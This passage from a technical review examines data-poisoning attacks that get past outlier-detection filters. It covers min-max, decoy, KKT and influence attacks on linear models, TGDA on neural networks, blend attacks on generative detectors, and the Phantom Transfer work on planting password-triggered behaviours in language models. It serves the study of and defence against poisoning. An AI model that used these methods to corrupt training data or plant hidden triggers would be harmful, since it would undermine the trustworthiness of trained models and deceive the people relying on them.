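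In 100 dimensions the inner ball holds only about 0.007% of that volume, so the model assigns almost no class 0 probability to it. Class 0 is actually ten times as common as class 1 in the inner ball, but under the model class 1 is about 14 times as common as class 0. Yet the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and the true distribution, the usual measure of fit, is only about 0.02 nats. An attacker can move any class 0 point from the shell inward by at most 0.1, and the model will confidently classify it as class 1. The point's likelihood under the model rises as it moves, so no upper threshold on the outlier score would catch the change.

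Training rewards accuracy on average, so a model can be badly wrong where data are rare and still fit almost as well overall. An attacker can look for those places. The proof rules out a guarantee for conditional models in general, but it doesn't show how often real ones fail.

Fetaya and colleagues trained conditional versions of Glow on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them using knowledge of the detector. One attack used gradients, with an added penalty for exceeding the detection threshold, and succeeded on only 3 to 6% of CIFAR-10 images. The other, the boundary attack, uses no gradients. It starts from a real image of the class the attacker wants the model to assign, then moves towards the image under attack while the model still assigns that class and the detector still accepts the result. The boundary attack succeeded on no MNIST digits but on every CIFAR-10 image, so testing with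 the gradient attack alone would have made the CIFAR-10 model look secure.

The boundary attack has to cross the region between two real images, so the researchers tested that region by blending pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On CIFAR-10 they tried 1,179 pairs, and the model accepted every blend, even though its threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of real test images. On average, the blends scored as slightly more normal than the photographs they came from. On MNIST digits, the model accepted all the blends in only 0.5% of pairs.

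Blending two photographs is a successful outlier attack that needs no optimization. An equal blend of photographs of a cat and a truck is plainly not a normal photograph, but blending lowers the contrast. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood.

When Fetaya and colleagues pasted MNIST digits onto backgrounds from CIFAR-10, the model still classified 98% of them correctly, but it now gave blends high likelihoods, as it had on CIFAR-10. The ease of classifying digits therefore does not fully explain the contrast with plain MNIST. They concluded that the problem comes from variation in the data that is unrelated to the label. MNIST has little of this variation, so a detector's success on MNIST is weak evidence that it will work on photographs.

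Their experiments also confirmed that a wrong label is hard to detect from the total score, even for models that classify well. An attacker who only flips labels would therefore not need to craft inputs.

### Using a generative model to attack

Attackers can also use generative models. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) trains a normalizing flow on clean images and uses it to search for adversarial examples. The attack converts an image into the flow's noise representation, samples points near it, and turns these back into images, keeping every pixel value within 8 levels of the original. It then runs the target classifier on each image and shifts the search towards the samples whose output probabilities came closest to a misclassification. The attacker needs access only to the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

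Because the flow has learned how real images vary, the changes tend to follow the shapes in the picture and look less like static. This made them much harder to detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested three detectors trained partly on examples of the attack. Two of them measure how unusual a classifier's internal features are. One uses the Mahalanobis distance (distance relative to the data's usual spread), and the other, Res-Flow, uses a normalizing flow. On CIFAR-10 both had an AUROC of about 0.67, compared with 0.98 against a similar attack that adds independent noise to each pixel. When the flow had random weights instead of trained ones, the AUROC rose above 0.99, so the attack was hard to detect because of what the flow had learned about the data. On images of house numbers the advantage was smaller, with AUROCs of about 0.65 for AdvFlow and 0.70 to 0.73 for the noise attack, and the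 third detector did slightly better against AdvFlow than against the noise attack.

AdvFlow shows that a search can stay close to the data while optimizing for another goal, in this case fooling a classifier. A poisoner would instead want to damage the next model to be trained. The search starts from normal images, so AdvFlow doesn't show that an attacker can disguise an outlier.

### The case for generative defences

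Defenders argue that a generative classifier leaves less room for such tricks because it uses the same likelihoods to classify inputs and detect outliers. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built classifiers from variational autoencoders. These classifiers pick the label y with the highest p(x, y), and reject the input if even that value is unusually low for the class. To pass as a dog, a picture of a cat would need a high p(x, dog), which means it would have to look like a dog if the model is accurate.

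The evidence was encouraging but limited. On MNIST, the classifiers resisted attack better than ordinary ones, and the detectors caught the attacks that distorted the digits most. A fully generative classifier classified fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so Li and colleagues reduced the task to telling airplanes from frogs. Under PGD at a strength of about 13 brightness levels, four such classifiers kept between 67% and 84% accuracy. At about 26 levels, the likelihood-based detectors missed attacks that fooled the classifier and were visible to the eye. Most of these attacks were also not designed to evade the detector. Li and colleagues designed one to fool both the classifier and the detector, and it evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often.

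Another approach trains the detector against outlier attacks directly. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained one detector for each class. This method is also known as generative adversarial training (GAT). The detector h_k for class k learns from unaltered images of that class and from images of other classes that PGD has altered to look as if they belonged to it:

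minimize over h_k: E_{x not in k} [ max_δ L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + E_{x in k} [ L(h_k(x), 1) ]

Here L is the classification loss, 1 means "belongs to class k", 0 means "does not", and δ is a perturbation within the permitted strength. Yin and colleagues interpret the detector's output as the negative energy of an energy-based model for the class. When they started from random noise and raised this output without a tight limit, the noise turned into recognizable images of the class.

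This is much closer to what a poison filter needs than hybrid training is. It defends against the outlier attack and also covers wrong labels, because a mislabeled image is an image of one class labeled as another. On CIFAR-10, two of the detectors had AUROCs of 0.923 and 0.955 when attacked at strength 8 with the settings used in training. With 500 steps instead of 40, these fell only to 0.920 and 0.950. Under the bell-curve scores and 5% threshold assumed earlier for DUO, such detectors would catch roughly 63 to 75% of the attacked images, or 190 to 225 out of 300.

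Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke both of these defences, along with eleven others. Nearly all thirteen had been tested against some adaptive attack, but the tests were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues tailored existing techniques and mostly simpler attacks to each defence. If the attack used in adversarial training often fails to find adversarial examples, the trained model won't withstand a stronger one, and they associate this weakness with GAT. They accept that some version of these defence techniques may improve robustness, but their results mean that GAT's AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95 are probably too optimistic.

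### Re-testing robust detectors

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested both directions of attack, mostly on detectors that score an image by a classifier's confidence or internal features rather than by a model of the pixels. They found that changing each pixel value by a single brightness level defeated several standard detectors. Their proposed training method, ALOE, uses perturbed versions of both normal images and outliers, and it improved AUROC under attack by up to 58 percentage points.

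*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) re-tested ALOE and other methods with strength-8 attacks on the detection score itself. It also proposed a detector, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). The table shows some of the paper's AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, averaged over eight sets of outliers. OpenGAN uses a GAN's discriminator. ViT is a large image classifier, here combined with the Mahalanobis distance. HAT is an adversarially trained classifier, and OpenMax is a score based on a classifier's outputs.

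| Detector | No attack | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN on pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN on learned features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ViT with Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE with OpenMax | 0.868 | 0.584 | 0.606 | 0.261 |
| HAT with OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

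When both the normal images and the outliers were attacked, all 26 existing combinations of model and score did worse than chance. This test is harsher than the one a poison filter faces, because a poisoner who can only add points cannot perturb the clean ones. When only the outliers were attacked, 12 of the 26 did better than chance, but the best scored only 0.648. None of those 12 was a generative detector, and the discriminator that worked directly on pixels almost always ranked the attacked outliers as more normal than real photographs.

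ATD, which held up best, is also partly generative. It trains a discriminator against a generator, as a GAN does, but both work on features from an adversarially trained classifier instead of on pixels. The discriminator trains on PGD-attacked versions of the real images and of a set of real outliers (photographs of food). The AUROC on attacked outliers fell to 0.147 with features from an ordinary classifier, and to 0.720 without adversarial training of the discriminator.

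Even so, an AUROC of 0.862 is not high for a filter. On the same bell-curve assumption, ATD would catch about 46% of the attacked outliers and let through about 160 of 300. These outliers also began as handwritten digits, flowers, birds and street scenes, so most looked very different from CIFAR-10 images before the attack. Poison that began closer to the training data would probably be harder to catch.

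### What this implies for diffusion scores

These experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and none attacked a diffusion-based detector, so they give only indirect evidence about the most accurate detectors of 2026. The best detectors in the comparison by Rouzoumka and colleagues measure how far a diffusion model's internal features lie from their average on clean data. This is similar to the Mahalanobis distance on ViT's features, which was nearly perfect without an attack but slightly worse than guessing when the outliers were attacked. The features come from a different network, but features that separate natural outliers well can still be easy to manipulate.

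Attackers can largely overcome the noisy gradients of diffusion scores with a standard technique, averaging the gradient over many random draws. Tramèr and colleagues list this among their basic tools. They also list a technique for attacking components that have no useful gradient, such as the image compressor in the score of Serrà and colleagues. The attacker replaces the component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

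The computation an attack requires is unlikely to protect the defender either. Crafting 300 poisoned images in 100 steps each takes 30,000 evaluations of the score, while filtering a training set the size of CIFAR-10 takes 50,000. Computing gradients and averaging over more noise would multiply the attacker's computation, but the defender cannot make the score much slower without also taking longer to check every honest example.

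## Min-max poisoning attacks and what they achieved

The attacks described so far only have to get an input past a detector. When the defender's model is a simple classifier, Steinhardt and colleagues found an efficient way to search for points that pass the detector and also damage the model. The same computation gives an upper limit on the damage any other attacker could do.

### Simplifying the attacker's problem

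The attacker chooses a poisoned set D_p of εn points to make the defender's model as bad as possible:

maximize over D_p: test loss of θ̂, where θ̂ = argmin_θ L(θ; (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F)

Here D_c is the clean training set, F is the feasible set, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L(θ; D) is the sum of the losses ℓ(θ; x, y) over a data set D. This is a two-level problem, with one optimization inside another. To judge any candidate poison, the attacker must work out which model the defender would train on it. Moving a poisoned point affects the test loss only through the retrained parameters. In general, nobody can solve two-level problems exactly in a reasonable time.

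Steinhardt and colleagues made three approximations.

1. They replaced the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data. The two are close if the training set is large and the model is regularized enough not to overfit.
2. They added the loss on the poison. Losses are never negative, so this can only overstate the damage, and it overstates it little if the model ends up fitting the poison well.
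3. They assumed that the defender keeps all the clean data. This changes little if the clean points that the filter removes have little influence on the model.

The attacker now wants to maximize the same quantity that the defender minimizes:

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

In this formula the attacker moves first and the defender responds. Swapping the max and the min reverses the order, so the attacker sees the model before choosing the poison. That can only help the attacker, so the swapped problem gives an upper bound:

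M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

The swap makes the problem much easier. Once the model is fixed, the attacker's best response is to put every poisoned point at the highest-loss point that the detector accepts. The attacker can then search for one email at a time instead of choosing 300 jointly.

### The algorithm

The attacker simulates the defender's training, starting from a blank model, and repeats three steps εn times.

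1. Search the feasible set for the point with the highest loss under the current model. This is the inner maximization.
2. Add that point to the poison.
3. Update the model with a gradient step that lowers U(θ), using the clean data and the new point, which gets weight ε.

As the model learns to fit the points it has seen, other points become the worst ones, and the attack moves to them.

How hard the first step is depends on the classifier and the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of θᵀx. It trains on the hinge loss, ℓ = max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), which is zero for points safely on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as a point moves to the wrong side. The highest-loss point is therefore the one with the smallest yθᵀx. If the filter accepts a ball of radius r around the class centroid μ_y,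 the answer is a formula:

x = μ_y − r · yθ/‖θ‖

The attacker starts at the centroid and moves straight towards the wrong side until reaching the edge of the ball. With the slab rule added, the solution has no simple formula, but standard software finds it quickly. The attacker solves the problem once for each label and keeps the point with the higher loss.

The rest of the algorithm works for a feasible set of any shape, even a list of separate points, provided that the attacker can find the worst point in the set.

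### An attack and a guarantee from the same run

U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every model θ. Whatever the attacker adds, the defender picks the parameters with the lowest training loss, so the defender's training loss can't exceed θ's. The poison can add at most ε times θ's loss on the worst point the filter accepts to θ's average loss on the clean data. Suppose θ has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of 2 on that worst point. With ε = 0.03, no accepted poison can push the defender's training loss above 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11.

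The algorithm computes U(θ) at every step and keeps the lowest value, U*. The points it collects along the way are also a real attack. Training a model θ̃ on the clean data plus those points gives a loss that an attacker can actually cause, so M must be at least that high:

(1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p) ≤ M ≤ U*

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the gap between the two ends is at most Regret(εn)/(εn). Regret is a term from online learning, where a learner updates its model after each new example. It measures how much more total loss the successive models incurred than the best single model would have. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, so the gap closes for large data sets.

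A small gap means that the attack is nearly the best possible for this objective and that the guarantee is nearly as tight as it can be. A large gap could mean that a better attack exists or that the bound is loose. Even when the gap is small, the guarantee covers the training loss, and it extends to the test loss only as far as the first and third approximations hold. A bound on the loss also bounds the error rate, because the hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so an average loss below 0.07 means an error rate below 7%.

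The defender of a running system could not compute this guarantee, because it requires the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues intended it for testing a defence at the design stage, on data sets known to be clean.

### Results against a fixed detector

They first tested the attack against an oracle that combined the sphere and slab rules and knew the true class centroids. They used two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from a neural network. The oracle held up very well on both, and even with 30% poison, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%. The guarantee limited the error to 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish for any attack.

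These guarantees are stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, which might just have been weak. Two older methods, label flipping and gradient ascent on the test loss, did less damage than the min-max attack, and gradient ascent seemed to get stuck in local optima. A defender who tested only those methods would have underestimated the risk, though in this case it was low anyway.

Text was much more vulnerable. Adding 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 IMDB film reviews (3%) raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter was strict and the attacker had no influence over it. In the paper's illustrations of these attacks, the thresholds are at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so the filter would discard about 30% of clean reviews. The attack still worked because the average positive and negative reviews are close together compared with the spread of the data, so a point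 can be well within the normal range for its label and still be on the wrong side of the boundary.

The upper bounds for text were much looser. Word counts must be whole numbers, which makes the inner maximization hard to solve. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored this requirement when computing the upper bound, but the attack had to satisfy it. For IMDB, with 89,527 distinct words, even approximate solvers were too slow, so the researchers solved the problem with fractional word counts and rounded the results at random. The 23% therefore comes from one imperfect attack, and the worst case could be considerably higher.

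### Moving the filter as well as the model

When the defender estimates the centroids from the poisoned data, some poisoned points can shift the filter while others exploit the shift, so the best attack may not put all the poison at one point. For a two-class SVM behind the sphere and slab rules, Steinhardt and colleagues showed that the attacker's best response to a given model needs at most four distinct points, which they found with another standard type of convex optimization. The proof that the gap closes no longer applies, because mixing two attacks that each pass the filter can produce one that does not.

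With 30% poison, the error on MNIST-1-7 rose from 1% to 40%, although the oracle version of the same filter had guaranteed at most 7%. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22%. The poison dragged one centroid sideways, which rotated the line along which the slab rule measures distance. The rule then accepted points far on the wrong side of the other class.

Such a large shift takes a lot of poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image data sets were safe with 5% poison or less. The attacks in the 2018 paper use at most 3%, where the filter's shift matters much less. Koh and colleagues found that updating the filter during the attack added only a few percentage points of error on the Enron spam data. In most of their experiments, they designed the poison against a filter fitted on clean data and tested it against one fitted on the clean and poisoned data together.

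### Decoy parameters

The original min-max attack has a weakness when the poisoned fraction is small. It maximizes the combined loss on the clean and poisoned data, which can be high even if the model classifies the clean data well, because the model fails to fit the poison. A learner gains little from fitting the poison when it makes up only 3% of the data. If the learner ignores the poisoned points, they have conspicuously high losses, so a detector that discards badly fitted points removes them.

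In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang addressed this by first choosing a bad model for the learner to end up with. Its parameters, θ_decoy, should give a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. The defender minimizes training loss, so if the decoy fitted the clean data badly, some other model would achieve a lower training loss no matter where the attacker placed the poison.

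To find a decoy, the attacker trains a model θ_c on the clean data, picks test examples that it fits poorly, flips their labels, and adds several copies of them to the clean training set. A model trained on this mixture becomes the decoy. The flipped examples serve only to find the decoy and do not go into the poison. Since θ_c already leaned towards the flipped labels, learning them should cost little accuracy on the clean data. Writing L̄ for average loss and D_flip for the flipped examples,

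L̄(θ_decoy; D_c) ≤ L̄(θ_c; D_c) + (|D_flip| / |D_c|) · L̄(θ_c; D_flip)

For example, if there is one flipped example for every ten clean ones, and θ_c has an average loss of 0.3 on the flipped examples, the decoy's loss on the clean data is at most 0.03 above the minimum.

The attacker then adds one condition to the inner maximization:

ℓ(θ_decoy; x, y) ≤ τ

The attack chooses each new poisoned point to have the highest possible loss under the current model but a low loss under the decoy (Koh and colleagues set the limit, τ, to 0.25). Training on these points moves the model towards the decoy. If this works, the final model fits the poisoned points well, and a loss-based detector has no basis for discarding them.

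The attacker does not know in advance which decoy model will work best, so they try many. Koh and colleagues generated 99 for Enron and dropped each one if another had both higher test error and lower training loss, which left 48. The attack can succeed without moving the learner all the way to the decoy, and attacks that fell short of a very bad decoy sometimes did more damage than attacks that reached a milder one.

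Decoys made the min-max attack much more effective. With 3% poison on Enron, the attack raised the test error to 23.7% with decoys and to 10.0% without them.

### Putting the poison in a few places

Concentrating the poison in a tight cluster helps it pass the loss rule as well as the nearest-neighbour rule, because fitting a hundred points in one place lowers a model's training loss more than fitting a single stray one. However, this might weaken the attack, since the attacker can no longer spread the points out.

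Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, one for each class, against a two-class SVM or logistic regression when the feasible set for each class is fixed and convex. Copies of those two points can induce any parameters that a more varied set of poisoned points could, without increasing the total number of points. The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies, which makes little practical difference when there are many.

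At the minimum of the SVM's training loss, the gradients from the data points and the regularization term sum to zero, so the poisoned points affect the model only through the sum of their gradients. Leaving aside points exactly on the margin, a poisoned point with positive loss contributes the gradient −yx, and one with zero loss contributes nothing and can be dropped. Three points labelled +1 with positive loss therefore have the same effect on the model as three copies of their average.

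The proof requires a convex feasible set so that the filter also accepts the average of points it accepts. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A ring is not convex, because the average of two points on opposite sides falls in the hole. The L2, slab, loss and SVD rules all have convex feasible sets. The nearest-neighbour rule's feasible set may not be convex, but a cluster of copies of the same poisoned point passes it anyway. With more than two classes, the attacker needs to place poisoned points at more locations, up to k(k − 1) for an SVM with k classes, or 90 for the ten digits.

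A defender might delete duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. For text, randomly rounding the word counts to whole numbers already makes the copies differ, but it spreads them out too much. Suppose a poisoned email has a fractional count of 0.01 for each of 5,000 words, so its squared length is 0.5. After rounding, it contains about 50 words and its squared length is about 50, so it may fall outside the ball. Koh and colleagues therefore constrained the expected length after rounding rather than the length before, and used each rounded email two or three times.

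### How much damage 3% poison did

Koh and colleagues ran each attack against the five simple detectors separately and counted only its weakest result. Adding about 124 poisoned emails to Enron's 4,137 training emails raised the error from 2.9% to at least 23.7%. On IMDB, the error rose from 11.9% to 29.2%. This exceeds the earlier attack's 23%, but the filters were also more lenient, discarding 5% of each class. On all ten MNIST digits, the error rose from 7.5% to 13.7%.

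Most of this damage comes from the attacker's control over the features. When Koh and colleagues limited an attacker to flipping the labels of examples chosen freely from the test set, 3% poison raised the error on Enron by about two percentage points, even though the L2 rule was the only defense.

The image data sets that Steinhardt and colleagues had certified remained hard to poison. Against the same filters, another of the 2018 attacks, the influence attack, raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had no noticeable effect on MNIST-1-7. Koh and colleagues suspect that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but leave the question open.

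### Two alternatives to min-max

The 2018 paper includes two other attacks, which approach the two-level problem differently.

The influence attack adapts the earlier gradient-based attacks so that the poison passes the filter. It estimates the gradient of the test loss with respect to a poisoned point x̃ as follows:

∂L_test/∂x̃ = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃

Here g is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The last factor measures how moving the point changes the gradient of its loss, H⁻¹ converts that into a change in the parameters, and g converts the parameter change into a change in test loss. After each step, the attacker moves the point back to the nearest place the filter accepts. Computing the H⁻¹ term is slow, and the search can get stuck.

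The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, starts from a decoy and asks which poison would make it the best-fitting model. At an optimum the gradients must cancel:

g_c + ε · ḡ_p = 0

where g_c is the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, including the regularization term, and ḡ_p is the average gradient of the poison. The attacker looks for accepted points that come as close as possible to satisfying this equation. For an SVM with a convex feasible set and a fixed split between the classes, the search is a convex problem.

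The table compares the attacks on Enron with 3% poison. The times are how long each attack needed to reach an error of 17%.

| Attack | Test error | Time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | The attacker can compute how training responds to each point; no decoy needed |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | A good decoy; a convex search problem; few classes |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | A good decoy; test data that resemble the training data |

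The influence attack was the slowest, even though it was the only one that used a graphics processor, and it was too slow to run on IMDB. It did somewhat better when it updated the filter at each step, reaching an error of at least 21%. The KKT attack reached an error of 27.8% on IMDB, close to the min-max result.

The KKT condition also shows why a filter can help without catching any particular attack. If no point the filter accepts has a gradient larger than G at the decoy, the poison can cancel the clean gradient only if ε is at least ‖g_c‖/G. With ‖g_c‖ = 0.06 and G = 2, the attacker needs at least 3% poison. If a stricter filter reduced G to 0.5, the same decoy would require at least 12%. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) develops this idea into a general theory, with an easily computed threshold for how much poison an attacker needs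 to induce given parameters. In its experiments on several data sets and models, the threshold was fairly accurate.

### What the attacker needs to know

To test how much the attacks depend on full knowledge of the defender, Koh and colleagues kept the poison for Enron fixed and varied the defender's regularization strength from a tenth to ten times the value the attacker expected. Against the L2 rule, the min-max attack still caused 22% error with the weakest regularization, while the error from the influence attack fell below 10%. Stronger regularization generally increased the error, even though it limits the influence of each training point. A heavily regularized model is less able to fit both the clean data and the poison, so it makes more mistakes on the clean data.

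The attacks also worked when the defender used a different loss function or stopped training after a single pass through the data, except that the loss detector then removed much of the damage. The defender's model determines which points pass this detector, so an attacker who guesses the model wrong will also misjudge which points pass. Koh and colleagues advise attackers to leave a larger safety margin for this detector. A detector whose details the attacker doesn't know may therefore offer some protection, though a defender should not rely on it.

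The min-max attack also suits fewer goals than the influence and KKT attacks. It uses the training loss in place of the test loss, which makes sense only if the attacker wants errors on ordinary data. An attacker who wants the filter to pass one company's spam would have to use one of the other two attacks, which can target any set of test examples.

A separate group has confirmed that the original min-max attack is strong. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested it on a logistic regression trained to tell dresses from coats in FashionMNIST. With up to 40% poison, the model lost about 19% of its accuracy, compared with about 3% under random label flipping. They also tested a defence borrowed from privacy research, which limits the size of each example's gradient during training and can add noise,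 rather than filtering the data. Limiting the gradients more than halved the damage from label flipping but did not reduce the damage from the min-max attack. However, Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and most attackers could supply far less than 40% poison.

### From linear models to neural networks

All the guarantees above require a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. The upper bound assumes that the defender finds the model with the lowest training loss. Training a network usually finds only a local minimum, and Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an attacker could try to steer it into a bad one. The algorithm can still produce poison for a network, but there is no guarantee that the poison is effective or that no other attack would do more damage.

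In practice, the min-max attack fails on neural networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, adapted both versions of it and compared them with their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). The table shows how many percentage points each attack reduced accuracy by on the ten MNIST digits with 3% poison. A negative number means accuracy rose.

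| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max (2017) | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Min-max with decoys (2018) | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Lu and colleagues blame the min-max objective, since a high training loss does not necessarily mean a high test loss. When they gave their own attack the same objective, it also stopped harming the networks. A flexible network can probably fit the poison, or ignore it, without changing how it classifies clean images. Decoys do not help much either, because attackers usually find them by flipping labels, and networks tolerate many flipped labels. When Lu and colleagues added as many flipped examples as there were clean ones, accuracy fell by only about 0.1 percentage points.

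TGDA returns to the two-level problem, trying to raise the loss on held-out data while accounting for how retraining on the poisoned data would change the model. Its formula for this is much like the influence attack's. The attacker trains a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones without changing their labels, rather than optimizing each poisoned point separately. This network produces all the poisoned points at once, so the running time does not grow with the poisoned fraction.

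The attack did more damage on CIFAR-10. With 3% poison, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, fell from 94.95% to 89.41%, roughly doubling its error. Computing the poison took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. The drop in accuracy was much smaller than on Enron, where the same fraction of poison lowered a linear model's accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The data sets may explain part of the difference, since even logistic regression lost less than three points on MNIST.

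The attacking network in TGDA is an autoencoder, which Lu and colleagues first trained to reproduce clean images, partly so that the poison would look normal. Without this pretraining, the poison was visibly different from clean images, and the attack lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.57 points instead of 1.50. In these experiments, the attack that stayed closer to the clean data did more damage, which is a problem for defenders who assume that harmful poison must look different. However, the pretraining may also have helped by giving the search a better starting point.

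TGDA does not explicitly try to pass a filter, but the filters Lu and colleagues tested did little against it. Discarding the 3% of training points with the highest loss reduced the damage to the three-layer network from 1.50 to 1.49 points. Sever, the most effective defence, reduced it to 1.32 points. Sever scores each example by its gradient and removes those that pull the model in an unusual shared direction. Lu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add a constraint to get past Sever as well. They did not test a generative detector.

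Attacks that steer a learner towards chosen parameters face the same obstacle as min-max attacks. Lu and colleagues note that one such attack, developed by Suya and co-authors (2021) for SVMs and logistic regression, applies only to convex models. Gradient canceling, an attack in the 2023 study of how much poison an attacker needs, outperformed earlier attacks both with and without several defences. It too assumes that the attacker knows the clean training data and the model's architecture, and according to the study, adaptive defences may stop it.

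Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, attack language models by planting chosen behaviours, including ones that only a password triggers, rather than by raising average error. They build on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits by training on that model's seemingly unrelated output. The poison survived all 11 filters and other data-level defences they tried, including one in which another model paraphrased every training example. This shows that poison can survive filtering even when the defender knows exactly how the attacker made it. They conclude that defenders should also inspect the model's internals and audit its behaviour after training. Their attack does not use a min-max search, so it is no evidence that such a search would work on language models.

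## Placing a generative detector inside the min-max attack

The min-max attack can work around any filter if the attacker can find the highest-loss point that the filter accepts. The second premise of the 2018 doubt is that attackers could find such points even when a neural network defines the boundary of the feasible set.

### The search problem

If the outlier score is −log p(x|y) and the cutoff for class y is τ_y, the inner maximization becomes

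maximize over (x, y): ℓ(θ; x, y)
subject to: log p(x|y) ≥ −τ_y

The attacker can add the decoy condition as before. When the learner is a linear classifier, the loss is easy to handle because it grows steadily as a point moves in one known direction, but the constraint is hard. When the learner is a neural network, the attacker has to search through two networks at once, and the min-max objective works poorly on networks even without a filter.

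This problem does not refer to a clean example, so the usual limit of 8 brightness levels does not apply. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes poisoning attacks that synthesize examples from scratch, and considers these examples much harder to detect than perturbed ones. Robustness to small perturbations is therefore not enough for a poison filter, because a detector could resist every change of 8 levels and still accept a harmful example outside that limit.

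### An exact case in 100 dimensions

The search has an exact solution when the data are Gaussian. Suppose that each class has variance 1 in each of 100 independent directions, and that the class means lie 2 units on either side of the boundary. A linear classifier with this boundary misclassifies 2.3% of new points. Suppose also that the defender knows the true density. Then

log p(x|y) = constant − ½‖x − μ_y‖²

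so the perfect density filter is just the L2 rule. The squared distance of a clean point from its mean follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, and 95% of clean points have a value below 124.3. A filter that keeps 95% of them therefore accepts everything within a radius of √124.3 = 11.15.

The attacker starts at the mean of the positive class and moves straight across the decision boundary to the edge of this ball. With a weight vector of length 1, the margin yθᵀx there is 2 − 11.15 = −9.15, and the hinge loss is 1 + 9.15 = 10.15. A slab filter that also keeps 95% of clean points accepts deviations of only 1.96 along the line between the means, so its worst accepted point has a margin of 0.04 and a loss of 0.96.

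The density filter is so much looser because it only measures total distance. A typical clean point deviates by about 1 unit in every direction, which adds up to a distance of about 10. The attacker's point deviates in only one direction, as far as the filter allows. A clean point would go that far in that direction with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁹.

The gap widens with the number of dimensions, while the slab's figure stays at 0.96.

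| Dimensions | Radius that keeps 95% | Highest accepted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 3.28 |
| 100 | 11.15 | 10.15 |
| 1,000 | 32.78 | 31.78 |

A stricter threshold hardly helps. Discarding half of the clean data would shrink the radius only to 9.97 and the highest loss only to 8.97. Rejecting points with unusually high likelihood does not help either, because the attacker can choose a point at the typical distance of 10.

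A high loss on one point does not necessarily mean many errors on clean data, so the following example shows how far an attacker with this much room could raise the test error. Suppose the attacker adds 3% poison, half at a single point labelled positive and half at its mirror image, labelled negative. The positive point lies 6.5 units beyond the boundary on the negative side and 6.5 units sideways, in a direction unrelated to the classes. Each point is 10.7 units from the mean of its labelled class, so the density filter accepts both, although the slab filter would reject them. For an SVM without regularization and with plenty of clean data, the gradients of the clean and poisoned points cancel when the boundary has turned by 45 degrees, which raises the test error from 2.3% to 7.9%.

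The density filter also misses most wrong labels. Genuine negative examples have an average squared distance of 116 from the positive mean, below the cutoff of 124.3, so about 70% of them would pass the filter if labeled positive, while only about 2% would pass the slab.

The same generative model could do much better with the label score log p(x|y) − log p(x). In this example, the score depends only on the position along the line between the means, and a filter that discarded the worst 5% by this score would allow a loss of at most 0.64. But the score is effectively a classifier, and a defender who could compute it accurately from trustworthy data would have little need to train another.

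### Adding a penalty for unusual points

With a real generative model, there is no formula for the worst accepted point. One approach is to drop the constraint and subtract a penalty instead:

maximize ℓ(θ; x, y) − φ · s(x, y)

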